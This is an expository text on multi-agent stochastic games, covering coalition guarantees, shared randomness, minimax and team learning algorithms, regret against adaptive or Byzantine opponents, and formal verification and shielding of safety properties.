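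In one equilibrium of the single-round matching game, each of the three agents flips a fair coin to choose left or right. Neither team member gains by changing its strategy alone, but if both switched to always picking left, they would double their chance of a match. Agent 3 could then respond by always picking right, which would leave the team with nothing. That outcome is also an equilibrium, because a team member who switched alone would only cause a mismatch.

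*The Complexity of Symmetric Equilibria in Min-Max Optimization and Team Zero-Sum Games* (Anagnostides, Panageas and colleagues, 2025) describes the team-maxmin equilibrium as the best Nash equilibrium for the team. Finding it is NP-hard. Finding an arbitrary approximate equilibrium is easier, because the running time grows only polynomially with the size of the game and the accuracy required. At very high accuracy, however, the paper proves that this too is as hard as a broad class of local search problems, even with only two team members. *Learning Equilibria in Adversarial Team Markov Games* (Kalogiannis, Yan and Panageas, 2024) gives an algorithm that learns an approximate equilibrium in stochastic games. But an equilibrium may be worth much less to the team than what the team can guarantee, as "always left" against "always right" shows.

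Hansen and colleagues prove that even approximating the guarantee is NP-hard for two team members and one opponent if the permitted error shrinks as the game grows, however slowly. For a fixed error, they give a method that is faster than exponential. Each member can come close to its best mix by choosing at random from a list of actions of limited length, possibly with repeats, so a computer can search through all pairs of lists. But with 100 actions per agent, payoffs between 0 and 1, and a permitted error of 0.1, each list has 922 entries, and there are far too many possible pairs to search.

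In the correlated version of the equilibrium, the team can coordinate in advance. Farina describes members meeting in secret before the game and putting several joint plans in separate envelopes. They pick an envelope at random and follow its plan without communicating again. In a one-round game this is the shared coin, and finding the best probabilities for the envelopes is a linear programme. The team gets more than it would without correlation, and its calculation is easier.

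Private messages during play can give a coalition more than shared randomness, but only if its members see different things, as partners do in bridge. In that case, even what the coalition can guarantee by randomising together can be hard to calculate. In the stochastic games considered here, every agent sees the state, so messages are useful only as a source of shared randomness.

### When only some members share a signal

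Real teams may have private links between only some of their members. *Dicey Games* extends one round of the matching game to three team members against one opponent. If all three randomise separately, they can guarantee a match with probability 1/8. If two of them share a signal, the probability rises to 1/4, and if all three share one, it rises to 1/2.

Suppose instead that each pair shares a random number between 0 and 1 that the third member can't see, so each member sees two of the three numbers. The best strategy is for each member to pick heads if both its numbers are above 0.3473, and tails otherwise. All three pick heads if all three numbers are above the threshold, which has probability 0.6527³, or about 0.278. All three pick tails if at least two numbers are below it, which is equally likely at this threshold. Three pairwise signals are only slightly better than one, and far worse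 than a signal that everyone sees.

This limit applies only if the members can't share random numbers. If they have time to exchange messages before acting, one member can choose a random number and send it to the other two, which restores the full 1/2.

### The same channel helps attackers

These calculations apply whether or not the coalition means well. Suppose agents 1 and 2 are trying to smuggle something past an inspector, agent 3, and each match is a successful delivery. They can guarantee 0.909 with a private channel and 0.323 without one. An assessor who wrongly assumes that they have no channel underestimates their guarantee by a factor of almost three. For a team of guards in the same position, the dangerous mistake is to assume that they have a private channel when they have none or the attackers can read it.

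Cutting a harmful coalition's channel is also less useful than it appears from these numbers, because it lowers only what the coalition can guarantee against an inspector who knows its strategy. If the coalition knows the inspector's routine instead, its members can agree on a fixed reply in advance and need no randomness. An inspector who tosses a fair coin limits them to 0.909 with or without a channel. The inspector can limit them to 0.323 only by finding out how each member randomises.

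Shared randomness is also easy to obtain. Farina notes that team members who can't talk before the game could use a common clock to seed a random number generator. If the opponent can read the clock and knows how the team uses it, the clock provides only a public signal. But if the members have exchanged a secret key even once, they can seed the generator with it and produce matching choices for as long as they like, provided the opponent can't break the generator. So it is safer to assume that a harmful coalition has shared randomness unless there is good evidence that its members never had a chance to exchange a secret. For a protective team, it is safer to assume that members randomise separately until its designers have built a private channel and checked who else can read it.

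## Can agents learn a guarantee by trial and error?

A learning agent can't solve Shapley's equation directly, because it has only a record of what happened when it acted. Guarantees are hard to learn from that record because they depend on everything the complement could do, including things it has never done. Learning them is easiest in a simulator, where the designers control both sides and can make the complement try everything.

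### Minimax-Q

Littman's minimax-Q estimates the entries Q(s, a, b) of Shapley's tables from experience. The entries can all start at zero. Suppose that in state s the coalition takes joint action a and the complement takes b, after which the coalition receives reward r and the next state is s′. The learner first solves a linear programme to find V(s′), the value of its current table for s′. It then moves one entry part of the way towards what it has just observed:

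$$Q(s,a,b) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a,b) + \alpha\,\bigl(r + \gamma V(s')\bigr)$$

The step size α is between 0 and 1. The learner doesn't need to know the transition probabilities, because likely next states occur more often and so count for more in the average.

In the three-agent game, let α be 0.5 and suppose all three agents pick left. The coalition earns 1, so the entry for "both left" against left rises from 0 to 0.5. The estimated guarantee stays at 0, because agent 3 could have picked right. If all three then pick right, the entry for "both right" against right also rises to 0.5, and the estimated guarantee becomes 0.25. The next time all three pick left, the result is worth 1 + 0.9 × 0.25 = 1.225, which raises the entry for "both left" against left to 0.8625 and the estimated guarantee to about 0.317. If play continues like this, the estimate approaches the correct value of 0.909.

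*A Multi-Step Minimax Q-Learning Algorithm for Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games* (2024) credits Littman and Szepesvári with the proof that minimax-Q converges to the value of the game with probability 1. As is usual for Q-learning, the proof requires that rewards be bounded and that every combination of state and joint actions occur infinitely often. The step sizes must also shrink slowly enough that their sum is infinite, but fast enough that the sum of their squares is finite. A step size of 1/n on the nth visit to each combination meets this condition. If the steps shrink too fast, learning stalls early, and if they don't shrink at all, random transitions keep disturbing the estimates.

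The proof relies on the same shrinking of errors that makes value iteration work. *A Unified Analysis of Value-Function-Based Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Szepesvári and Littman, 1999) shows that a learner that updates its entries one at a time converges if a simpler procedure that updates them all together converges.

The complement has to try every action during training, though it doesn't have to play well. If the kitchen's robot never blocks the bay, the entries for blocking keep their initial values, so the guarantee that the pharmacy's pair calculates is partly a guess.

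### Independent learners

Ordinary Q-learning leaves the opponent's action b out of its table. Each entry Q(s, a) averages over the opponent's past actions, and the update uses the largest entry for the next state, as if the opponent would keep playing the same way. In matching pennies, a matcher that has seen more tails than heads will pick tails every time. An opponent that also learns will then switch to heads, and the two can keep switching in response to each other indefinitely. Ozdaglar and colleagues cite several papers from the 1990s in which independent learners fail to converge for this reason.

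Agents can learn independently and still converge if they use a different rule. In fictitious play, which Brown proposed in 1951, each agent tracks how often the other has chosen each action and plays a best reply to those frequencies. Robinson proved in the same year that the frequencies converge to an equilibrium when the agents repeat any two-player zero-sum game. In matching pennies, the agents keep switching between heads and tails, but each agent's share of heads approaches one half. Shapley later found a non-zero-sum game in which the frequencies don't converge. Ozdaglar and colleagues describe similar rules that converge in zero-sum stochastic games, even if the agents can't see each other's actions.

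*Actor-Dual-Critic Dynamics for Zero-sum and Identical-Interest Stochastic Games* (Donmez, Arslantas and Sayin, 2026) describes a recent version in which each agent updates three things at different speeds. Its estimate of how good each of its own actions is in each state changes fastest. Its strategy moves more slowly towards whichever action currently looks best, and its estimate of how good each state is changes slowest. While the state values barely change, the agents are in effect repeating a fixed one-round game in each state, and best-reply learning works in such games if they are zero-sum.

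Each agent also acts at random a small fraction of the time. Donmez and colleagues prove that learning converges to an approximate equilibrium, with an error proportional to that fraction. The proof covers two-agent zero-sum games and games in which all agents share one reward. In the zero-sum case, an agent's equilibrium strategy secures the value of the game, so the agents learn a guarantee. But the proof assumes that both agents follow the same learning rule, and a real opponent may not.

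### How many episodes it takes

Convergence "in the end" may be too late to be useful. Bai, Jin and Yu (2020), in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning with Self-Play*, count the episodes needed when one algorithm controls both sides of a zero-sum game. Suppose that an episode has H steps, the game has S states, and the two sides have A and B actions. The aim is a pair of strategies from which the two sides could gain no more than ε in total by switching to best replies. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the numbers of episodes are:

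| Method | Episodes |
|---|---|
| Best earlier method with polynomial running time | H⁵S²AB/ε² |
| Optimistic Nash Q-learning | H⁵SAB/ε² |
| Optimistic Nash V-learning | H⁶S(A + B)/ε² |
| Minimum for any method | H³S(A + B)/ε² |

Nash Q-learning keeps an upper and a lower estimate of every table entry. With rewards between 0 and 1, the upper estimates start at H and the lower ones at 0. The gap narrows with more visits, so an untested action looks attractive to both sides and they try it. In Nash V-learning, each side keeps estimates only for its own actions instead of a table of joint actions, so A + B replaces AB. Both methods can produce strategies that come close to the value of the game even against a best reply.

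The pharmacy's pair has 9 joint actions and the kitchen's robot has 3, so AB is 27 and A + B is 12. Replacing AB with A + B saves a factor of 2.25, which is smaller than V-learning's extra factor of H in any episode of three or more steps. With twelve robots on each side, AB is about 282 billion and A + B is about 1.06 million, so V-learning has a large advantage. But A + B still triples each time both coalitions add a member.

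### Learning as a team

The number of samples needed grows much more slowly if each team member learns only about its own actions. For a team against one adversary, Kalogiannis and colleagues prove that the samples their 2024 algorithm needs grow polynomially with the number of states, 1/(1 − γ), the inverse of the permitted error, and the sum of all the agents' action counts. For twelve robots against a thirteenth, with three actions each, that sum is 39. The agents see the state and their own rewards but not each other's actions, and they hardly need to communicate except to take turns updating their strategies. The best earlier algorithm, from 2023, required a full description of the game.

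The algorithm computes an approximate Nash equilibrium in separate stationary strategies. This is harder than an ordinary minimax problem because a team of separate agents can score worse halfway between two strategies than at either one. A merged coalition that mixes two strategies half and half gets the average of their results against any given opponent. But in one round of the matching game, with agent 3 tossing a fair coin, the separate team scores 0.5 if both members always pick left and 0.5 if both always pick right. Halfway between these, each member tosses its own coin and the team scores only 0.25. A learner that improves in small steps may fail to get past such dips.

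The adversary's side is also difficult, because its strategy affects which states come up, so its total reward isn't a simple average of its choices. Kalogiannis and colleagues describe the adversary's behaviour by how often, with discounting, it takes each action in each state. Its total reward is then a weighted sum of these frequencies, but the frequencies available to it depend on what the team does. A small penalty on the squares of the frequencies ensures that the adversary has exactly one best reply to each team strategy, so its best result changes smoothly as the team's strategy changes. The adversary learns its best reply, each team member takes a small step down the slope of the adversary's best result, and the process repeats.

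These steps end where the slope is close to zero, and the guarantee there may be far below the team's best. Suppose two robots are carrying a bed and can use either of two lifts, while the adversary can do nothing. They score 2 if both choose the fast lift, 1 if both choose the slow lift, and 0 if they choose differently. If both always choose the slow lift, neither gains by switching alone, so this is an equilibrium. If each starts choosing the fast lift 10% of the time, their average score falls to 0.81 × 1 + 0.01 × 2, or 0.83. Small steps therefore lead them back to the slow lift and a score of 1, although they could guarantee 2 by both choosing the fast lift.

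No fast method is likely to avoid every such trap, since finding the team's best separate strategies is NP-hard. But calculating what a given set of strategies guarantees is much easier, because an adversary facing fixed stationary strategies only has to solve an ordinary Markov decision process. Designers can train a team from many starting points, calculate the guarantee of each result and keep the best.

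### An adversary who knows more

In all these games, every agent sees the full state. Aggarwal and How (2026), in *Beyond Bayesian Nash*, study teams that don't. In their main example, a Blue team searches a network for a flag that a Red team defends. Red knows where the flag is, but Blue has only rough odds, such as 60% right and 40% left. Under the standard approach, Bayesian Nash equilibrium, Blue maximises its average result given those odds. Blue can then do very badly if the odds shift, especially if Red can influence them. In an example with three possible locations, the odds shift from 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3 to 0, 0.05 and 0.95.

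Blue could instead maximise its result at the worst location, but this may sacrifice a lot for a location where it would do badly anyway. Here is an invented example:

| | Flag on the left | Flag on the right |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of winning with strategy 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Chance of winning with strategy 2 | 0.15 | 0.80 |
| Best chance if Blue knew the location | 0.20 | 0.90 |

Strategy 1 has the better worst case, 0.20 against 0.15, but most people would still choose strategy 2, and regret explains why. An agent's regret is how much less it earned than some benchmark. Compared with the best that an informed Blue team could do, strategy 1 has a regret of up to 0.70 and strategy 2 of at most 0.10.

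Aggarwal and How propose an equilibrium in which Blue minimises its largest regret over the locations that aren't rare under the original odds. They assume that rare locations stay rare, but let the odds of the others change freely. To find such strategies, each team builds a list of trained strategies. A solver finds approximately the best mix of the strategies on each list, deep reinforcement learning trains new replies to those mixes, and the replies join the lists. In experiments on capture-the-flag games, Blue did substantially better at its worst location with the resulting strategies than with Bayesian equilibrium strategies.

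The theory assumes that mixing two Blue strategies never gives less than the average of their results. This assumption fits a team with shared randomness, but it can fail when members randomise separately, as in the matching game. The method also tests strategies only against the replies that reinforcement learning found. It may have missed a more damaging reply, so the finished strategy still needs testing against attackers trained to beat it.

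### Two standards for learning during play

Outside a simulator, a learner controls only its own side and pays for its mistakes as it goes. Liu, Wang and Jin (2022), in *Learning Markov Games with Adversarial Opponents*, compare two standards for it. Let V* be the value of the game, and let μₖ and νₖ be the strategies that the learner and the opponent use in episode k. The first standard measures how far the learner's total over K episodes falls short of the value:

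$$\sum_{k=1}^{K} \bigl(V^* - V(\mu_k,\nu_k)\bigr)$$

The second measures how far it falls short of the best fixed strategy in hindsight:

$$\max_{\mu} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \bigl(V(\mu,\nu_k) - V(\mu_k,\nu_k)\bigr)$$

The second standard is stricter because the strategies it considers include the optimal one, which earns at least V* against any opponent. Liu and colleagues illustrate the difference with a rock-paper-scissors opponent who plays rock for the first half of the games and paper for the second half. If a win scores 1 and a loss −1, the equilibrium strategy of choosing at random averages 0, the value of the game. Always playing paper wins the first half and draws the second, averaging 0.5.

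Learners can meet the first standard against any opponent. According to Liu and colleagues, the R-max algorithm (2002) earns an average close to the value of the game, and later algorithms achieve similar or better results. Learners often cannot meet the second standard. For example, in a 21-step game, the opponent opens or closes a door at the last step, and the learner earns 1 if the door opens. One possible opponent opens it only if the learner's first 20 moves, each left or right, match a secret sequence.

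The opponent could always keep the door closed, so the value of this game is 0 and any learner meets the first standard. The best fixed strategy in hindsight enters the right sequence and earns 1 in every episode. The learner gets no hint until it happens to enter that sequence, which is one of 1,048,576.

Liu and colleagues prove that this kind of problem is unavoidable if the learner sees only the opponent's actions. The table summarises their results. In it, a "memoryless" strategy is one that uses only the current state and step number.

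| What the learner sees | Benchmark | Opponent | Regret after K episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opponent's actions | Best memoryless strategy | One fixed strategy with memory | At least of order min(K, 2^H) |
| Opponent's actions | Best memoryless strategy | Picks at random from H memoryless strategies | At least of order min(K, 2^H)/H |
| Opponent's full strategy after each episode | Best memoryless strategy | Anything | At most of order √K |
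| Opponent's full strategy after each episode | Best strategy of any kind | Uses only a small set of strategies | At most of order √K |
| Opponent's full strategy after each episode | Best strategy of any kind | Any memoryless strategies | At least of order min(K, 2^H) |

When regret is of order √K, the average shortfall per episode becomes ten times smaller with a hundred times as many episodes, but when regret is of order K, the average shortfall doesn't approach zero. In the second row, each of the opponent's strategies is simple, but the learner doesn't know which one it faces in a given episode, so the opponent's choice of strategy acts as a hidden part of the state. In the third row, an opponent who reveals its strategy also reveals the secret sequence, so the learner needs only one episode to find it.

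Few opponents reveal their strategies, and even when one does, the learner may not be able to compute its reply in a reasonable time. Liu and colleagues prove that keeping regret below order K is computationally hard, even if the learner knows the rules of the game. It remains hard when the opponent also picks at random from a small, known set of memoryless strategies and reveals its choice after each episode.

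### Why a best reply can be harder than an equilibrium

Bai and colleagues had already found a similar barrier. They proved that learning a best reply to a fixed but unknown opponent is as hard as a problem called learning parity with noise. In this problem, a solver sees random strings of bits and is told, for each string, whether the number of ones in certain secret positions is odd or even. Some of these answers are wrong. If they were all right, the solver could find the positions with simple algebra. With errors, nobody knows a fast method, and computer scientists believe that none exists.

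The difficulty comes from the opponent's memory. If the opponent's strategy were stationary, the learner would face an ordinary Markov decision process, but an opponent with memory can base its next move on a secret pattern in the history of play.

Learning a best reply to one particular opponent can therefore be harder than learning an equilibrium, which secures the game's value against all opponents. The equilibrium depends only on the game, while a best reply also depends on what the opponent has in memory. Bai and colleagues also conclude from this result that no efficient algorithm for stochastic games can work by giving each side its own learner with low regret against arbitrary opponents. That approach does work in one-round zero-sum games, where two learners with low regret in hindsight reach an equilibrium on average, even if each ignores the other's methods.

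### Opponents who react to the learner

Regret in hindsight is misleading if the opponent would have reacted to a different strategy. Suppose an opponent in the prisoner's dilemma copies whatever the learner did in the previous episode. A learner that always defects earns 1 per episode from the second episode on. No other strategy would have earned more against the moves the opponent actually made, so the learner's regret in hindsight is zero. But if the learner had always cooperated, the opponent would have cooperated too, and the learner would have earned 3 per episode.

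*Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries* (Nguyen-Tang and Arora, 2024) therefore uses policy regret, which compares the learner's total reward with what it would have earned by using a fixed strategy from the start, given how the opponent would have reacted to it. In the example, policy regret grows by 2 per episode.

The first result is that low policy regret is impossible against an opponent with unlimited memory. Such an opponent can punish the learner forever for what it did in the first episode, and the learner can't undo its mistake after discovering it. Limiting the opponent's memory isn't enough, because even an opponent that ignores the learner can change its strategy from episode to episode in ways that take exponentially many episodes to learn.

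Suppose the opponent has a short memory and always reacts to the same strategies in the same way. The learner could still have to try nearly every strategy it has, because seeing how the opponent reacts to one strategy may not help it predict the reaction to another. With three actions, 20 states and ten steps, there are 3²⁰⁰ deterministic memoryless strategies, a number with 96 digits.

Nguyen-Tang and Arora reduce policy regret to order √T over T episodes by adding a third condition, consistency, which requires the opponent to react similarly to similar strategies. When the opponent remembers more than the learner's current strategy, the bound also gets worse if some states are reachable but very rare. Consistency is plausible for customers responding to a price or citizens responding to a tax. But an attacker has no reason to be consistent, and a learner can't confirm that an opponent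 is consistent without trying the strategies that consistency would let it skip.

### Attackers inside the team

All the opponents so far have been outside the coalition. *Online Security Learning in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems under Hidden Byzantine Attacks* (Sun and Wang, 2026) considers a team in which some members are secretly compromised. ("Byzantine" is a computer science term for components that may do anything while appearing to work.) At each step, a central controller plans an action for every member. The compromised members see the whole plan and can replace their own actions before the team carries it out. They can remember everything and randomise their actions. The controller sees its own plans, the rewards and the states, but not who is compromised, which actions they replaced or what the team actually did. The same members stay compromised throughout.

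A strategy's guarantee in this model is what it earns on average against the most damaging replacements. Sun and Wang prove that if the controller's strategy is memoryless, memoryless attackers can do as much damage as any others. The proof works backwards from the last step, where the attackers choose the replacement that gives the lowest reward for the current state and plan. At each earlier step, they choose the replacement that minimizes immediate reward plus expected future reward.

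Past play doesn't matter because the attackers have the same replacements available whenever the same state and plan recur, and attacking now doesn't limit later attacks. It would matter if different members could be compromised at different times, or if the attackers could make only a limited number of replacements. The attackers may also need to remember past play if the controller's strategy depends on it.

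The controller doesn't need memory either, and it gains nothing by randomising, because the attackers see each plan before they act. If they have to act without seeing the plan, the controller may need to randomise, as in matching pennies.

Learning the best guarantee is harder than calculating it. Let v* be the best guarantee available, W(πₖ) the guarantee of the strategy that the controller uses in episode k, and mₖ what that strategy earns on average against the attackers' actual behaviour. Sun and Wang split the total shortfall in two:

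$$\sum_{k=1}^{K}\bigl(v^*-W(\pi_k)\bigr) = \sum_{k=1}^{K}\bigl(v^*-m_k\bigr) + \sum_{k=1}^{K}\bigl(m_k-W(\pi_k)\bigr)$$

The first sum on the right compares the best guarantee with the team's actual earnings, so it is the kind of regret R-max controls. The second measures how much less the team would have earned if the attackers had done as much harm as they could, and the controller can't observe it.

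A simple example shows that this second sum can stay large forever. An honest member chooses between two routes. One earns 1 whatever the compromised member does, and the other earns 1 only if the compromised member cooperates. If the compromised member always cooperates, both routes earn 1 every time, so the controller can't learn which route is safe from any amount of data. Every learning method therefore has an expected total shortfall of at least K/2 in some version of the game, even if the controller knows who is compromised.

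Sun and Wang bound the first sum for their learning algorithm by order H²S√(AK), where A is the number of joint actions. The bound holds however the attackers behave, and the algorithm doesn't try to identify them. If the attackers always do their worst, the second sum is zero and the same bound applies to the whole shortfall. The bound is smaller than the one from a direct adaptation of earlier work by a factor of √S, or about 89 for a game with 8,000 states.

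The result is far from practical. The algorithm has to solve a difficult optimisation problem in every episode, and Sun and Wang assume this is possible without giving an efficient method. The constants in their explicit bound are also so large that, for a team with 9 joint actions, 8,000 states and ten steps per episode, the bound is no better than assuming the worst possible result every time until about 190 quadrillion episodes have passed. Real learning may be much faster than this worst-case bound suggests, but the paper has no experiments to test that.

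The controller learns most from attackers who do as much damage as they can from the start, but attackers who are waiting for one decisive moment have reason to cooperate until then. The designers would therefore have to supply the damaging replacements themselves in a simulator, or learn a model of what each member's actions do and verify the team's strategy against it.

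## How are guarantees of safety over time stated, checked and enforced?

The guarantees so far are about expected sums of rewards. A sum is a poor way to state a rule such as "never collide", because deliveries can make up for collisions. Suppose the pharmacy's pair gains 1 point for each delivery and loses 5 for each collision. A strategy with 100 deliveries and no collisions scores 100, while one with 120 deliveries and two collisions scores 110. Raising the penalty to 50 reverses the order, but a strategy that delivers fast enough can make up for any finite penalty. Discounting also reduces the weight of late collisions.

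"Reach the exit before the kitchen's robot" is also awkward to express with rewards, because whether an arrival deserves a reward depends on who arrived earlier. The designers have to add that history to the state. Even then, they can't tell from the expected total reward how likely the bad outcome is.

### Reading a formula

Logics such as ATL and PATL can state such rules directly. ATL (alternating-time temporal logic) expresses what a coalition can bring about whatever the other agents do, and PATL adds a probability threshold. *Reasoning about Strategic Abilities in Stochastic Multi-agent Systems* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2024) credits PATL to Chen and Lu. Another version, rPATL, also covers expected rewards, such as the lowest expected number of steps in which a coalition can reach an exit.

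Here is a formula about collisions:

$$\langle\!\langle 1,2\rangle\!\rangle\; P_{\ge 0.95}\,[\,G^{\le 100}\; \neg\,\text{collision}\,]$$

| Part | Read aloud |
|---|---|
| ⟨⟨1,2⟩⟩ | Agents 1 and 2 can ensure, whatever agent 3 does, |
| P≥0.95 | that with probability at least 0.95, |
| G≤100 | at every step up to the hundredth, |
| ¬collision | there is no collision. |

For "reach the exit first", the part in square brackets becomes "¬rival out U we are out", where U means "until". The rival must not get out until a member of the coalition does, and a member of the coalition must eventually get out.

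The 0.95 applies to the whole run, so the risk allowed at each step is far below 5%. If the best play leaves a 1 in 2,000 risk of collision at every step, the chance of 100 safe steps is 0.9995¹⁰⁰, or 0.951, and the formula is true. If the risk is 1 in 1,900, the chance falls to 0.949 and the formula is false. Zhang and colleagues propose another logic, PAMC, which can express a claim that PATL can't, namely that at each step the coalition can stay in the safe region with probability at least 0.9. That claim guarantees only about a 1 in 38,000 chance of staying safe for 100 steps.

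The formula is also true whenever suitable strategies exist, even if agents 1 and 2 have learned worse ones. To check the strategies they actually use, a tester can hold those strategies fixed and calculate the most damage agent 3 could do.

### From formula to number

A model checker is a program that takes a description of a system and a formula, and works out whether the formula is true of the system. PRISM-games is one for stochastic games. Santos (2020), in *Automatic Verification and Strategy Synthesis for Zero-sum and Equilibria Properties*, describes version 3.0, which added games where agents move simultaneously. (It can also look for equilibria between agents with different goals.)

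To evaluate the collision formula, the checker lists every state that the game can reach. It treats agents 1 and 2 as one player, which assumes that they share randomness. It gives each state a value of 0 if there is a collision and 1 if not, and updates these values 100 times. In each update, states with a collision stay at 0, and every other state gets the value of a table like Shapley's, but without rewards or discounting, whose entries are the average values of the possible next states. After 100 updates, the value of the starting state is the highest probability that the pair can guarantee of avoiding a collision, and the checker compares it with 0.95.

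*Verification of Robust Multi-Agent Systems* (Berthon, Katoen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example small enough to work through by hand. Two companies share a river whose water quality is high, normal or low. At each step, each company either treats its wastewater or discharges it untreated. The quality rises or stays high if both treat it, and falls if neither does. If only one does, high quality stays high with probability 0.75 and otherwise becomes normal, while normal quality is equally likely to become high or low.

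Suppose the first company wants to keep the river from reaching low quality. Its best strategy is to always treat, and the most damaging reply is to always discharge. The guarantee from high quality with k steps to go is therefore 0.75 times the value for high plus 0.25 times the value for normal, both with k − 1 steps to go. From normal quality, it is half the value for high with k − 1 steps to go.

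| Steps to get through | Guarantee from high quality | Guarantee from normal quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.875 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.781 | 0.438 |
| 4 | 0.695 | 0.391 |
| 5 | 0.619 | 0.348 |

Starting from high quality, the first company can avoid low quality for five steps with probability at least 0.6, but not 0.7. The two companies together can do it with certainty.

PRISM-games automatically solves a benchmark game in which a radio user tries to send messages past a jammer. *Robust Verification of Concurrent Stochastic Games* (He and Parker, 2026) reports results for it. With six time slots, the game has 531 states, and the user can get at least half its messages through with probability 0.84 whatever the jammer does. With twelve slots, the game has 1,623 states and the probability is 0.77. The calculations took 0.3 and 1.4 seconds, respectively.

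### What a checker can't handle

The main obstacle is the number of states. In another benchmark, two robots cross a square grid. The game has 226 states when the grid is four squares wide, 3,970 at eight squares and 20,450 at twelve. Santos names scalability as one of the main bottlenecks of model checking. Compact data structures have helped considerably with simpler models without competing agents.

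In He and Parker's tests, running time depended even more on the number of actions available to agents than on the number of states. A communication network with about 105,000 states took almost an hour. A model of a wireless protocol with about 413,000 states took under four minutes, because its agents almost never have more than one available action.

Berthon and colleagues point out that the question of what a coalition can achieve is undecidable when agents see only part of the state and can remember everything they have seen. No algorithm can answer it correctly in every case, however much computing time it has. This is true even if nothing in the game is random.

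Limiting the agents' memory makes the problem decidable, though still hard in the worst case. Each agent has a fixed number of memory states and updates its current state after every observation. This is more flexible than remembering the last few observations. With two memory states, a robot can remember forever whether an alarm has ever sounded, while a robot that recalls only its last ten observations forgets the alarm after ten quiet steps. Because memory is limited, a negative answer means only that no strategy with that much memory works.

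### When the probabilities are uncertain

A model checker treats transition probabilities as exact, but designers usually estimate them from data. Suppose each of the river's uncertain probabilities could be off by 0.05. In the worst case, high quality lasts with probability 0.70 instead of 0.75, and normal quality becomes low with probability 0.55. The guarantee for five steps then falls from 0.619 to 0.529.

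He and Parker's robust concurrent stochastic games, introduced in January 2026, extend this idea to games in general. Each state and joint action has a set of possible transition probabilities instead of one. An imaginary player, "nature", picks from these sets to hurt the coalition, so it effectively joins the complement. For a goal such as reaching an exit, the table entries become

$$Q(s,a,b) = \min_{P\in\mathcal{P}(s,a,b)} \sum_{s'} P(s')\,V(s')$$

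where 𝒫(s, a, b) is the set of possible probabilities. If the set gives a range for each next state, the minimum is easy to find. The checker starts every next state at the bottom of its range and then assigns the remaining probability to the worst states first, up to the top of their ranges. The rest of the calculation is unchanged. He and Parker prove that the guarantee is the same whether nature chooses before or after the players.

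In the jamming game, errors of up to 0.01 lower the guarantee from 0.84 to 0.80 with six slots and from 0.77 to 0.71 with twelve, because the errors add up over more steps. The robust checks took at most about twice as long as ordinary ones, and the largest models had more than two million states. Robustness adds much more running time when agents have different goals and the checker looks for an equilibrium. For the two robots on the twelve-square grid, allowing for the same uncertainty raised the running time from 9 seconds to 48 minutes.

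It may be too pessimistic to assume that nature can choose probabilities separately for every state and joint action. A wet floor, for example, probably makes robots slip along the whole corridor, but under this assumption nature can make each square slippery only when that does the most harm. Berthon and colleagues allow several probabilities to depend on one shared unknown, such as the wetness of the floor. If the number of unknowns is fixed, their bound on the difficulty of the problem is no worse than for separate errors, but it rises sharply if the number can grow.

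A more important assumption for safety is that every version of the game has the same possible transitions, so only their probabilities can vary. If the designers gave a collision zero probability, it has zero probability in every version that the checker analyzes.

Reinforcement learning researchers study a similar model, the distributionally robust Markov game, in which agents look for strategies with the best expected reward under the worst transition probabilities within some distance of an estimate. Most of their methods learn from samples instead of analysing a complete model, and He and Parker note that this work doesn't provide the guarantees of formal verification.

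### Learning the game from samples

*Robust PAC Learning of Concurrent Stochastic Games* (He and Parker, September 2026) combined the two approaches. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", meaning that with probability at least 1 − δ, the answer is within ε of the right one. The learner knows the states, actions, rewards and which transitions are possible, but not how likely each transition is. It controls both players while it learns.

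After n visits to a state and joint action, the learner has an estimate of the next-state probabilities. It treats the true ones as lying within a total distance α of that estimate, where

$$\alpha = \sqrt{\frac{2}{n}\,\ln\frac{2^{|S|}-2}{\delta'}}$$

Here |S| is the number of states, and δ′ is the small part of the permitted failure probability set aside for this estimate. Over H steps with rewards of at most R, such an error changes a player's expected total reward by at most ½RH²α. The learner stops once this bound is no more than ε/4 for every state and joint action, and then solves the robust game.

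These formulas demand a lot of data. With four states, four joint actions, three steps, R = 1, ε = 0.2 and δ = 0.05, each combination needs about 577,000 visits. To collect them efficiently, the learner treats combinations it hasn't visited enough as targets, and picks the joint strategy with the best worst-case chance of reaching one. If p is the chance of reaching the hardest combination under the best such plan, the number of simulated plays is at most of order

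$$\frac{R^2H^4|S|^2|A|}{p\,\varepsilon^2}$$

leaving out logarithms, where |A| is the number of joint actions.

In general, the learner returns either an approximate equilibrium or a certificate that no exact stationary equilibrium exists. In a zero-sum game, the equilibrium strategies secure each side's guarantee to within ε. He and Parker tested the method on six small games. Whenever an exact stationary equilibrium existed, the learner's strategies did as well as those from a checker that knew the true probabilities. Learning a traffic-merging game took 6.9 million plays. In a game where the useful states were hard to reach, targeted exploration took 43 million plays and random exploration took 730 million.

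In one test game, a player hides and has to run home past an opponent with a single snowball. The player can guarantee success with any probability below 1, but not with probability 1. If the player runs with a tiny probability at each step, an opponent who throws will almost certainly waste the snowball, and if the opponent never throws, the player eventually gets home. The learner found a strategy that hides with probability 0.999. A formula that is true in this game with a threshold of 0.99 becomes false if the threshold is raised to 1.

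In the tests, the number of plays grew roughly with the fourth power of the number of steps, in line with the bound. A three-step game took 5.9 million plays, so if that growth continued, a 100-step version would take several trillion. The learner also has to control both players, so it can't learn against a real attacker.

### Blocking unsafe actions

A shield can prevent accidents during training, which checking the strategy afterwards can't do. It is a program that reads the current state and blocks every action that could lead to a violation, both while the agents learn and after their release. The agents can learn any strategy that uses only the remaining actions.

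To build a shield, a program starts with all the states in which nothing has gone wrong yet. It removes every state where all the available joint actions might lead outside the set, and repeats this until there are no more states to remove. For example, if a robot at full speed can't brake in time from one square away, the program removes that state first, then any state from which the robot can't be sure of avoiding it. In the remaining states, the shield allows only joint actions that are certain to keep the agents in the set. The agents can then stay safe forever if they start there.

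The calculation counts every outcome with a probability above zero. Building a shield therefore requires knowing which outcomes are possible, but not how likely they are. Errors in the probabilities don't weaken the shield unless the model leaves out a possible outcome. A shield also can't make agents achieve anything, since robots can satisfy a rule against collisions by never moving.

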